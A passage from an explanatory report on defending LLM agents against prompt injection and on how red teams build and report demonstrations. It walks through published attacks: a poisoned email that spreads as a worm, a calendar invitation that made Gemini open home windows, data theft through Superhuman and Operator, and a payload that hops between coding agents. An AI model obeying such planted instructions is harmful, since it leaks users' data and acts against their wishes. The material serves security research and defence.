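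David C also cites a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A recruiter wouldn't let an applicant send interview invitations from the company's account, so a model that has read an applicant's CV shouldn't be able to send them either. If the context contains text from several people, the model should presumably have only the privileges of the least trusted.

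The rule is hard to follow. Applied strictly to the calendar attack on Gemini, it would have stopped the assistant from reading private meetings once it had read a stranger's event description, leaving it unable to answer many ordinary questions about the user's day. A developer who wants to follow the rule and still have the assistant answer those questions has to split the work between components, so that only the one that reads the stranger's text loses its privileges.

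*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build such limits into an agent. All six share a principle close to David C's rule: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

The strictest pattern is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A support chatbot, for example, might choose between a link to the customer's last order and a link to the password settings. An agent that follows the plan-then-execute pattern can receive results, but it has to fix its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, text planted in the calendar can't add a recipient or a new call, but it can still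 change the contents of the email.

Map-reduce suits the recruiter's tool. A separate model call reads each CV and may return only a number, and an ordinary program then ranks the numbers. The hidden line can raise its own applicant's score, but it can't lower a rival's or send an email. The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this arrangement. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text, and the privileged model refers to the results by label without being able to read their contents.

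In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes its plan as a computer program. The last pattern, context minimisation, deals with direct injection. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database query, then delete the message from the context so that any instruction to offer a huge discount is gone before the model writes a quote.

All six patterns make agents somewhat less general. An agent can't settle its plan in advance if each step depends on what it learned from the last one, as is often the case when debugging a program. The patterns also don't suit skills, whose instructions the agent is meant to follow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

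### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. It corrects a weakness in the dual LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without having read the planted text.

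CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs to extract something from the notes, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return its answer in a set format, such as an email address.
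4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from that answer inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

A payload in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notes. It can still change the address, but the new address carries a tag that traces it to the notes. If a policy lets the assistant email only trusted recipients, the system will refuse the address or ask the user. CaMeL's tags serve the same purpose as Hardy's capabilities did for the compiler, which is to record whose authority is behind each value.

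Tags could also help against some task tampering. In the marketplace dispute, a policy could require the refund figure to come from the platform's order record, which would block a false figure in the buyer's evidence. But tags can't help when the answer has to come from untrusted text. If a CV makes the quarantined model return a score of ten, the score will be wrong even though CaMeL correctly records that it came from the CV.

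### What CaMeL costs and where it leaks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL independently on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that switching on its policy checks halved the share of users' tasks it completed. This is probably because many banking tasks require the agent to use an amount or account number from a bill, which a strict policy treats as untrusted. An assistant that fails at half of what it could otherwise do will be hard to sell, though the drop may be smaller for other kinds of work.

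They also found two ways for secrets to slip past CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL refuses to run a program that sends an email only if the user's balance exceeds a certain sum, because the email would reveal something about the balance. But a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL tags a variable when the program changes it in a step that depends on the secret, but adds no tag if the program skips the change. A later step can then read the unchanged variable and send the email.

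The other leak arises because CaMeL lets the agent try again after a policy blocks a program. Whether the policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can answer a yes-or-no question about that secret, and repeated attempts with different questions can reveal all of it. Neither flaw lets planted text determine the plan, but both show that containment depends on tracking information accurately.

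Garby and colleagues built an agent in a language whose tracking they had proved sound with a proof-checking program. On the same banking tasks, it completed about as many as CaMeL did with its checks off, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. This suggests that containment doesn't have to halve the number of tasks completed, but the evidence covers one set of tasks and comes from the agent's own developers.

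CaMeL also checks its policies one tool call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might detect that the approval is missing only at the last step of a long investigation. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs and sends any violation back to the privileged model for repair. It can also enforce rules about a complete task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every incident it opens. The check is conservative, so it will block some safe plans.

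Simpler limits can leave an agent more useful. Rahman and Kim split their agent into a planner and a reader, which brought the attack success rate to zero while the agent kept 90 per cent of its utility. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that permission limits reduced utility on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points, with simulated human approval for some actions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule-based gate between an agent and its tools, with an isolated environment behind it. Attack success fell from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent, but the gate wrongly blocked 20.4 per cent of legitimate actions, or 11.1 per cent after case-by-case review. The tests differ too much to compare these losses fairly, but each defence made the agent less useful.

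### Rules on outgoing data

A developer can also guard against data theft by restricting the outward channel, one of the three conditions it requires. The surest method is a list of approved destinations. In Rahman and Kim's tests, such a list stopped every attack by construction, because the rule doesn't depend on the content of the data and so disguising the data can't get around it. The list also blocks legitimate messages to anyone not on it.

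Filters that inspect outgoing data are less certain to work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But Rahman and Kim's filter failed every time the model disguised the secret with ROT13, a simple letter-swapping code that the filter wasn't built to undo. Such filters seem to work only if their developers have anticipated the disguises that attackers use.

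Attackers can also steal data through an approved destination. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI, which could load images from a Google documents address. That address also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a web request. A planted email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of private messages to the attacker's form. As with the Teams service in EchoLeak, the form was on the approved list because somebody had trusted the whole address without checking everything it could do.

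### Would containment survive an adaptive attacker?

An attacker facing CaMeL gains little from a more persuasive payload and would instead look for a gap in the policy or a careless approver. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* treated the success of such attacks as an open question and set out a test to settle it. The attacker would know the policy and try to forge the labels that record where data came from, talk the user into approving a harmful step, and extract secrets from the pattern of refusals. An attack success rate that stayed near zero would better support the field's confidence in containment, while a rise like the one seen with the twelve defences would mean that researchers had repeated an earlier mistake.

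There is reason to expect containment to do better than trained models or detectors, which respond to wording in ways nobody can fully list. A rule that allows email only to three addresses has no wording for an attacker to vary. But the leaks in CaMeL and the Superhuman case show that real systems fail through gaps in their rules, and adaptive attackers are good at finding gaps. Any promise should therefore be narrow and name a specific action, because none of these rules can guarantee that attackers can't steal data.

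### Approval and fatigue

Human approval works less well in routine use, although it seems like the safest form of containment because a person can notice problems that no rule covers.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often people approve actions that go beyond what an agent should do. When participants decided on actions as the agent worked, they approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3 per cent. Letting people write their own rules in advance didn't help, and in the initial sample it blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than deciding case by case. The study covers overreach in general, and an attacker who words a request to look routine might get approval even more often.

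People stop reading permission prompts when they are frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge. For example, when an agent asks to run a set-up script, the user may see the script's name but not its commands.

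These problems also occur in other software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) draws on older research that found few people understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, and many accepted a consent box because it resembled others they had clicked through. It also cites work showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved. The Cursor flaw was an example of this.

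Designers can ask users for approval less often and show them more each time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan once instead of each step. The coding agent Devin does this, then asks again before its changes go into the project. Plan approval fits well with plan-then-execute designs, because the agent can't depart from the list of tool calls that the user saw. An ordinary agent may depart from the plan the user approved. Containment can also reduce the number of approval requests. If fixed rules settle the ordinary cases, users are more likely to answer the few remaining requests carefully.

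### What a security team can honestly say

Every defence leaves some risk, so a team needs to describe each defence without overstating what it does. The sentences below assume that the team has tested the defence and that the stated limits are in force.

| Defence | What a security team can say | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted content | "In our tests, the model followed fewer simple planted instructions." | An attacker who revises the wording can still persuade the model. |
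| Training the model to rank instructions | "This model resists the attacks we tried better than the last one did." | Attacks unlike the training examples may work. |
| Detecting attacks | "We block many known attacks and keep a record of them." | New wordings, disguises and false statements get through, and a warning may come after the harm. |
| Fewer tools and lower privileges | "After reading a stranger's text, the assistant has no tool that can make a payment." | An attacker can misuse the tools that remain or falsify the answer. |
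| Separated components | "Text in a document can't choose which tools the agent calls." | It can still change the values and wording that go into those calls, and the tracking may have gaps. |
| Fixed rules on outgoing data | "The application can send data only to the destinations on this list." | A listed destination may store the data or pass it on where an attacker can read it. |
| Human approval | "The assistant asks a person before it takes any of these actions." | People approve harmful requests, and a prompt may not show what the action will do. |

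## How practitioners build a demonstration

A security team can state a residual risk accurately and still leave a product team unsure what it means for their own assistant. A demonstration, also called a proof of concept, shows them by running a working but harmless attack. Biehl and Künnemann (2024), in *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs*, describe its uses for software that guards cryptographic keys. The people who run a system may not believe an attack affects them, or they may believe it but have to convince their managers that it's urgent. Biehl and Künnemann assert, without testing the claim, that a demonstration helps in both cases. They add that an attack that exists only in a model of the system may fail on the system itself, so a demonstration also checks whether the attack works.

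### What a demonstration has to establish

It's easy to make a chatbot say something odd, as Twitter users did with the remote-work bot in 2022. A product team can reasonably dismiss this because only the person who typed the instruction saw the result. It's harder to dismiss an email from a stranger that makes an assistant move a marked test record out of an employee's account. The record is invented data containing a unique code, so finding that code in an outside mailbox shows that the attack worked.

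The second kind of demonstration shows the team a realistic attacker, an ordinary user action and a consequence that the business cares about. Willison describes a 2024 attack on Google AI Studio by Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, that had all three. Rehberger uploaded a set of employee reviews, one of which contained a payload. AI Studio then sent summaries of the uploaded files to an outside server through image addresses, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Many employees can write something that ends up in their own review, a manager might well upload a batch of reviews for analysis, and any company would care if the reviews leaked.

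A demonstration also has to be repeatable. If an attack works once in fifty attempts and the security team shows only the success, an engineer who tries it twice will probably see it fail both times and may close the report.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, warn red teams against collecting clever "gotcha" flags and want them to find out what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. Getting the assistant to send a record out of an account usually reveals this, because somebody gave the assistant permission to send it, whereas getting an odd reply seldom does.

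### Permission, scope and threat model

Suppose a company is testing an internal email assistant among 300 employees. The assistant can search a user's mailbox, read messages and send email to any address without the user's approval. The company's red team wants to know whether an outsider could use it to steal data.

The team first gets written permission from the assistant's owner. The document lists the accounts the team may touch, the dates, the person to call if something goes wrong and the conditions for stopping. It also covers systems that other companies run, since the assistant's owner can't authorise an attack on the model's supplier or the email host. OWASP (2025) announced a guide to red teaming generative AI. Resilient Cyber lists its main steps, which begin with objectives and scope and end with a debriefing. Outside researchers have no such permission and usually test only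 on accounts they own. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) did this when they attacked Google's Gemini.

Practitioners next write the threat model, a short statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. In the example, the attacker is anyone who knows an employee's email address. They want payroll data, but they have no account at the company and can't see how the assistant responds. The employee asks the assistant what's new in their inbox.

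The team chose payroll data by asking the product's owners what the assistant must never do, a question that Majumdar and colleagues recommend asking before anyone builds the system. The choice matters because attacks differ greatly in difficulty and harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff gave an agent five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. Large-scale data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because the harm would be so much greater. Attacks that made the agent run a malicious program often succeeded and could do serious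 harm. A red team that demonstrated only the innocuous email would have a high success rate but would give executives little reason to worry.

### Test accounts and a harmless payload

The red team creates a test employee and an outside mailbox that it controls. In the employee's inbox, it puts an invented payroll record for a fictional person, with a random reference code that appears nowhere else. Using real payroll data would make the demonstration itself a data breach.

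The test employee has the same permissions as the people in the pilot, and the inbox contains several hundred ordinary invented messages. An almost empty inbox would make the attack look easier than it is. Greshake and colleagues saw a similar effect when they planted instructions in software packages to influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. The attack worked in small examples but was significantly less effective in larger applications, where the planted text was only a small part of what Copilot might read.

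The payload should do only enough to show that the attack works. In the example, it instructs the assistant to find the message with the reference code and send its contents to the team's outside mailbox. It deletes nothing, names a single recipient and doesn't copy itself into the outgoing message. If the dangerous action is running a program, the team can run it in an isolated software environment, such as a container. CAISI's staff gave the agent a container to stand in for the user's computer.

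The team also keeps the payload in a restricted folder, since an attacker could reuse it, as apparently happened in the Cline case.

### Trials, a control run and a recording

Before counting any results, the team decides what counts as success and how many trials to run, and commits to reporting them all. Success here means that the reference code reaches the outside mailbox. A draft that the assistant never sends doesn't count, though the team records it.

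The team should write the payload using one set of user requests and count its successes on another. Otherwise the demonstration may show only that the attack works on the requests it was written for. CAISI's staff and British colleagues developed their attacks on a random subset of an office assistant's tasks and tested them on the rest. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and workplace chat applications, which suggests an attacker may not need to know much about the target's set-up.

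Repeated trials matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may use its tools differently each time. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. Greshake and colleagues removed most of this variation in their own test applications by setting the model to choose its most likely words. This makes a result easier to reproduce, but a team testing a finished product should use the same settings as its users.

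The control run uses the same email with the payload removed. The invented team runs 20 trials with the payload and 20 without, in random order, and restores the mailbox and clears the assistant's memory before each one. The record leaves the account in 11 trials with the payload and none without. If the payload made no difference, those 11 transfers could equally well have fallen on any of the 40 trials. The probability that all 11 would fall among the payload trials is

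$$\binom{20}{11}\Big/\binom{40}{11} \approx 0.00007,$$

or about one in 14,000. A more reliable attack needs fewer trials. Five successes out of five, against none out of five in the control run, would happen by chance only once in 252 times.

Without a control run, the team might mistake an ordinary error for the effect of an injection. Greshake and colleagues ran one when Bing Chat, given a planted instruction, misdescribed a news article. Without the instruction, Bing Chat summarised the same article correctly. They still couldn't tell whether the instruction alone had caused the error or whether the model's earlier answers in the conversation had contributed. Starting each trial in a new conversation rules out the influence of earlier answers.

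Finally, the team records one successful trial from start to finish, with the employee's screen beside the log of tool calls. The screen shows a normal summary of the inbox, while the log shows the assistant searching for the payroll message and sending it out. A real employee would see only the screen and think nothing had happened. Because the recording shows only one success, the team also reports that 11 of the 20 trials succeeded.

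### One finding, written twice

The executives need to know what could happen and what they have to decide. The team's invented one-page finding for them reads as follows.

> One email from a stranger can make the email assistant send private data out of the company. The employee who receives it doesn't have to open it or click on anything. They only have to ask the assistant what's new in their inbox, as most people in the pilot do every morning. The security team tried this 20 times on a test account. In 11 trials, the assistant sent an invented payroll record to an outside mailbox while the employee's screen showed a normal summary. When the team removed the hidden instruction from the email, the assistant sent nothing in 20 trials. No real data left the company. The pilot's logs show no sign of a real attack, but they may not be complete. All 300 people in the pilot are exposed today.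 Engineers can add a confirmation step in about two weeks, and the head of product needs to decide by Friday whether to stop the assistant from emailing outside addresses until then. The security team recommends doing so, although people in the pilot would have to send their own replies to customers. The confirmation step will not prevent a stranger's email from making the assistant give a false summary.

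The page doesn't explain how language models work. It also omits the percentage for 11 out of 20, because readers might mistake it for the chance of a breach. It includes the cost of the recommended action so that executives don't have to ask.

Engineers need enough detail to reproduce the attack and to check a fix. Their version describes the same trials.

| Item | Details for engineers |
|---|---|
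| Version | Assistant build, model version, system prompt version and date of each trial |
| Permissions | Search mailbox, read messages, send to any address without confirmation |
| What the attacker needs | An employee's email address |
| Entry point | The body of an unread email, which the application adds to the context |
| User action | Any of eight requests for a summary of new mail |
| Tool calls in a successful trial | Search for the payroll message, read it, send its contents to the outside mailbox |
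| Test for success | The reference code arrives in the outside mailbox |
| Results | 11 of 20 with the payload, 0 of 20 without it; in 3 other payload trials, the assistant wrote a draft but didn't send it |
| Cause | The sending tool accepts any recipient, even after the model has read an outsider's text |
| Proposed fix | Ordinary code holds each message to an outside address until the user confirms the recipient and full text |
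| Evidence | Payload, logs and recording in a restricted folder |

The table lists the sending tool's permission as the cause, although the model also contributed by following the instructions in the email. The company can change the permission itself. If the engineers' version blamed only the model, the engineers might instead wait for a better model or add a line to the system prompt.

### The rerun after the fix

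Majumdar and colleagues advise organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix causes no new problems. Without those steps, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

The invented team repeats its original 20 trials, then runs another 40 using new payloads written by a colleague who knows how the confirmation step works. The test employee declines every request for confirmation, and the record never leaves the account. Even if all 60 attacks fail, the calculation for trials with no successes still allows a true success rate of up to about 5 per cent. The code is stronger evidence because it holds every message to an outside address for confirmation, and the team uses the trials to look for gaps in it.

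According to the log, the assistant also tried to send the record in 26 of the 60 trials. Injected instructions can still change the model's behavior, and only the confirmation step prevented the theft. A real employee might approve some of those requests. If the team reported only "0 of 60", a later manager might assume the model was no longer vulnerable and remove the confirmation step as an annoyance. The team also checks that the assistant can still reply to customers once the user confirms.

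A rerun needs new payloads because a fix may work only against the old ones. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the strongest attack that the red team developed for the new version.

### The 2023 demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues

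When Greshake and colleagues set out to show that indirect injection was possible, few finished products gave a model access to email or memory, so they built their own chat application. It had tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. All the tools returned content the researchers had prepared, and the application couldn't contact any real system.

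In one demonstration, the assistant read a poisoned email, looked up the user's contacts and sent the payload on to them, as a computer worm would. In another, it saved part of a payload in its notes. The researchers reset the assistant, which then behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It read the note and came under the payload's control again. It began to talk like a pirate, which is harmless and hard to mistake for normal behaviour.

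The researchers also tested a real product, Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They put payloads in hidden comments in web pages and opened those pages in Edge. The pages were stored on their own computers, so nobody else could come across the payloads. One planned attack needed Bing to find a second payload through web search, which would have meant publishing it, so they ran that attack only in their own application.

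One payload directed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher, playing a journalist, asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about the journalist's plans and work, then whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" website with a personal code attached. The payload contained only the goal, and the model generated its side of the conversation.

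These demonstrations established that the attack was possible, which was new at the time, but they are weaker evidence about the risk to users. The email worm shows what a model would do with certain tools, but the researchers chose those tools. The Bing Chat results come from a real product, but the researchers opened the prepared page themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get a victim to visit it. Greshake and colleagues didn't measure success rates, because the result depended on how each conversation developed. They reported that payloads often worked on the first attempt, and they left spelling mistakes in the payloads to show how little skill the attacks required.

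### "Invitation Is All You Need"

Two years later, Nassi and colleagues could attack Gemini, an assistant that already had the dangerous permissions. It could read a user's email and calendar, open apps on an Android phone and control devices in the home. The researchers wanted to counter what they describe as an industry belief that attacks on AI products need rare expertise, expensive computers and inside knowledge.

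Most of their attacks started with a calendar invitation that had a payload in its title. Google had built Gemini as a central model that passes tasks to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. Only the central model could start an agent, so the calendar agent couldn't open a window directly. But the central model received the calendar agent's output, including the title. The payload was an instruction to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then call the home agent to open the windows. When the user asked about their week and then thanked Gemini for the answer, the home agent opened them.

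The team used only their own accounts and homes, and made videos for Google and the public. They describe 14 attack scenarios, but not all of them include new demonstrations. For disinformation, they rely on earlier work by Rehberger, and they present a worm as something an attacker could build from their method of stealing emails.

To rate the risks, they adapted a standard from the car industry. A scenario's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. By their definitions, a typical attack here needs a laptop, a graduate's computer skills, the victim's email address and less than a day's work, and it can start at any time with a common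 request:

$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5.$$

Anything 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A matrix then combines likelihood with impact to give the ratings below. The last column shows their estimate of the risk with proposed defences in place.

| Scenarios | Initial risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming the user's video, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
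| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, switching on a boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting or adding events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 per cent of threats are rated high or above, but the table shows ten out of 14, or 71 per cent. Counting video streaming twice, because they demonstrated it through both a calendar invitation and an email, would give 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent.

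"Very likely" describes how easy an attack is to attempt. The score doesn't account for how often Gemini obeyed the payload, how many people would want to open a stranger's windows, or calendar settings. A user can choose to show invitations only from known senders, which would block a stranger but not a former partner or a colleague. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting.

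The residual ratings are even less certain, because the team re-scored the attacks without running them again. They assumed that an attacker facing the defences would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the average score to $7/6$ (1.17), just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any score would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return the six medium risks to high. The assumption about processors is doubtful, since human contestants found ways past all the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. But several of the proposed measures are forms of containment, which that contest didn't cover.

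The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In its response, which the paper reproduces, Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although videos show the attacks on a working product. Google still treated the report as a high priority. It required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, improved its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks with many variations and said the tests confirmed its defences were robust, but it gave no figures.

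That rerun was the right kind of test, though it may not have covered enough. Miggo's attack, disclosed in January 2026, showed that attackers could still use the calendar after the demonstrated attacks were fixed.

### Rehberger's published accounts

Rehberger, who runs the blog Embrace The Red, has probably published more of these demonstrations than anyone else. In August 2025, the blog ran a series on flaws in AI agents, mostly coding agents, with subjects including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Devin. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 18 with a video. The series aimed to teach developers, testers and users to spot common mistakes, according to *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (Embrace The Red, 2025). Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called it "fantastic and horrifying". Rehberger reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing, and some vendors fixed them within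 days while others never did.

Many of these demonstrations work because Rehberger studies a product's safeguard and finds an action it doesn't cover. Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, usually asked for confirmation before it submitted a form. Willison describes how Rehberger made a web page that sent text to a server as soon as anyone typed it, with no submit button. A post on GitHub then led Operator to copy a private email address from a logged-in account and type it into that page. This gave OpenAI a specific problem to fix, since the confirmation rule applied to pressing a button when it should have applied to data leaving the browser.

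*AgentHopper*, the last post in Embrace The Red's August series, describes a riskier experiment in which one payload could spread between four coding agents. The payload contained separate instructions for each agent, and each agent followed the ones meant for it. An infected agent would run a program that added the payload to the developer's other projects and uploaded them to GitHub, where a colleague's agent might read them. Rehberger added a safety switch that asked for approval before the program changed each project, and published the post only after the vendors had fixed the flaws. The switch relied on Rehberger answering correctly every time. A company repeating such a test would be safer using a private server with no internet connection.

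A demonstration also needs to identify the right weakness. In August 2026, Rehberger claimed an 80 per cent success rate for an attack on Claude Code. A reader noted that the agent had never followed instructions from the malicious website, so the attack wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense. The danger to the user is the same, but a defence against planted instructions wouldn't address it.

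### Teaching games

People who have never seen an injection can try one in an online game. In Gandalf, which the AI security company Lakera released in 2023, the player tries to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Each level adds a defence, such as a stricter instruction or a check on the chatbot's reply. In Tensor Trust, which researchers released the same year, each player writes instructions to protect a virtual bank account, then tries to get past the instructions other players have written.

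Players of these games quickly learn that a rule in a system prompt is only a request, and that somebody will find a wording that gets around it. An executive who has spent ten minutes extracting a password from a model will probably follow a technical finding more easily. In Tensor Trust, developers also practise writing defences and see strangers defeat them.

But both games teach direct injection. The player attacks a chatbot, sees every reply and can keep trying, whereas the attacker in the email example sends a message to someone else's assistant and may never see the result. The games also have no tools, no innocent user and no valuable data. They are useful preparation for a demonstration, but winning one doesn't show whether a company's own product is vulnerable.

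### Where demonstrations mislead

A demonstration presents an attack selected because it worked. *Agents of Chaos*, an account of a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents, notes that one concrete counterexample under realistic conditions is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. One example can't show how common the problem is. A red team may try 50 payloads and show only the one that worked. This is fair because an attacker would also keep trying until one worked, but the team should report the 49 failures so that its audience can judge how much effort the attack took.

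A test can also exaggerate the danger by granting permissions that real users don't have. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports on a flaw that let other browser extensions control Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by forging a mouse click. The security company that found it rated the flaw high by default and critical if the user had switched on a mode called "Act without asking". The attack didn't involve injected text, but permissions affect the severity of injections in the same way. If the invented red team had given its test employee permission to send email without confirmation, which real users didn't have, its 11 successes would have come from a setup that nobody used. Testers can understate the danger by using cautious default settings that many employees have turned off. The test should use the pilot's actual settings.

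Biehl and Künnemann point out that an exploit written for one configuration may fail on another, even when the second system has the same flaw. For example, a payload that names a tool will fail if the tool has a different name in another department's assistant. Engineers there can't tell whether they are safe until someone has adapted the payload to their set-up and tried it.

Model updates can also disrupt live demonstrations, because the supplier may change the model overnight and a payload that worked the day before may fail. Greshake and colleagues warned that nobody could guarantee an exact reproduction of their Bing Chat results, because they had no control over the model's settings and the product kept changing. A recording labelled with the date and model version avoids this risk, but it shows only that the attack worked at that time. If the live attempt fails, the team should say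 so and test new payloads before anyone treats the update as a fix.

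## Whether demonstrations change decisions

Security teams demonstrate attacks to get someone to fix a product, delay it or knowingly accept its risk. Many believe that a working attack makes these decisions more likely, but it may change nothing, and no published trial appears to have tested this for prompt injection. The evidence is indirect and comes from practitioners' accounts, experiments with frightening messages, and studies in which researchers warned people about flaws in their systems.

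### The case for showing an attack

One example is enough to prove that something can happen. If engineers say that a stranger's email can't make their assistant send out a payroll record, a recorded transfer with a control run beside it disproves this without an argument about how language models work. A benchmark score is easier to dismiss, because the engineers can reply that their product differs from the model tested.

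A demonstration may also persuade people who can't follow a technical report. Biehl and Künnemann call a proof of concept "irrefutable evidence" that an attack affects a system, even for people who don't understand how the system works. In their field, software searches a mathematical model of a security device for attacks and reports them as formal derivations, which most of the device's operators couldn't read. But those operators can understand a program that pulls a secret key out of their own device. An executive who doesn't know what a token is can likewise see that a payroll record has left the company.

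A demonstration is strong evidence that a flaw exists. It doesn't show how often attackers will try to exploit the flaw, what a fix will cost or who will pay for it, so a manager can accept the evidence and still leave the product unchanged.

### Accounts of changed decisions

After Nassi and colleagues reported their calendar-invitation attacks, Google decided to make Gemini ask for more confirmations. This is one of the clearest public accounts of a demonstration changing an AI product.

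This account doesn't establish that the demonstration changed Google's decision. Google may already have planned the confirmations, or may have been responding to the prospect of publication. Nobody knows what it would have done if it had received only a written description of the same flaw. Collecting more accounts wouldn't solve the problem, because teams tend to build demonstrations for their most serious findings, which managers are more likely to fix anyway.

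A large company could run a proper trial. Its security team would write a report on every finding, choose by lot which ones also get a demonstration, and count how many lead to a product change within 60 days. Suppose 40 per cent of the written reports lead to a change. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need about

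$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6-0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

findings. Detecting a rise to 50 per cent would take about 384 in each group. Few companies have that many findings about prompt injection, so several would probably have to pool theirs.

### Fear and remedies

Psychologists have run many experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to get people to act. A demonstration resembles them in showing an audience the harm they may face if they do nothing.

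*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended action by an average of $d = 0.29$, where $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The effect was larger when the message assured people that the action would work or that they could carry it out. The researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

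Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked at those two assurances separately. They combined 158 comparisons between a fear appeal and either a milder message or no message, with 19,736 participants in total. The overall effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.31.

| What the message said about the remedy | Comparisons | Average effect ($d$) |
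|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing | 60 | 0.18 |
| It may not work | 17 | 0.23 |

If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 0.35 means a random person who saw the fear appeal would outscore a random person from the comparison group about 60 per cent of the time. For an effect of 0.18 the figure is 55 per cent, and with no effect it would be 50. The remedy therefore helps, but even the better messages change most people's behaviour little. Telling people they were capable of taking the action made no significant difference.

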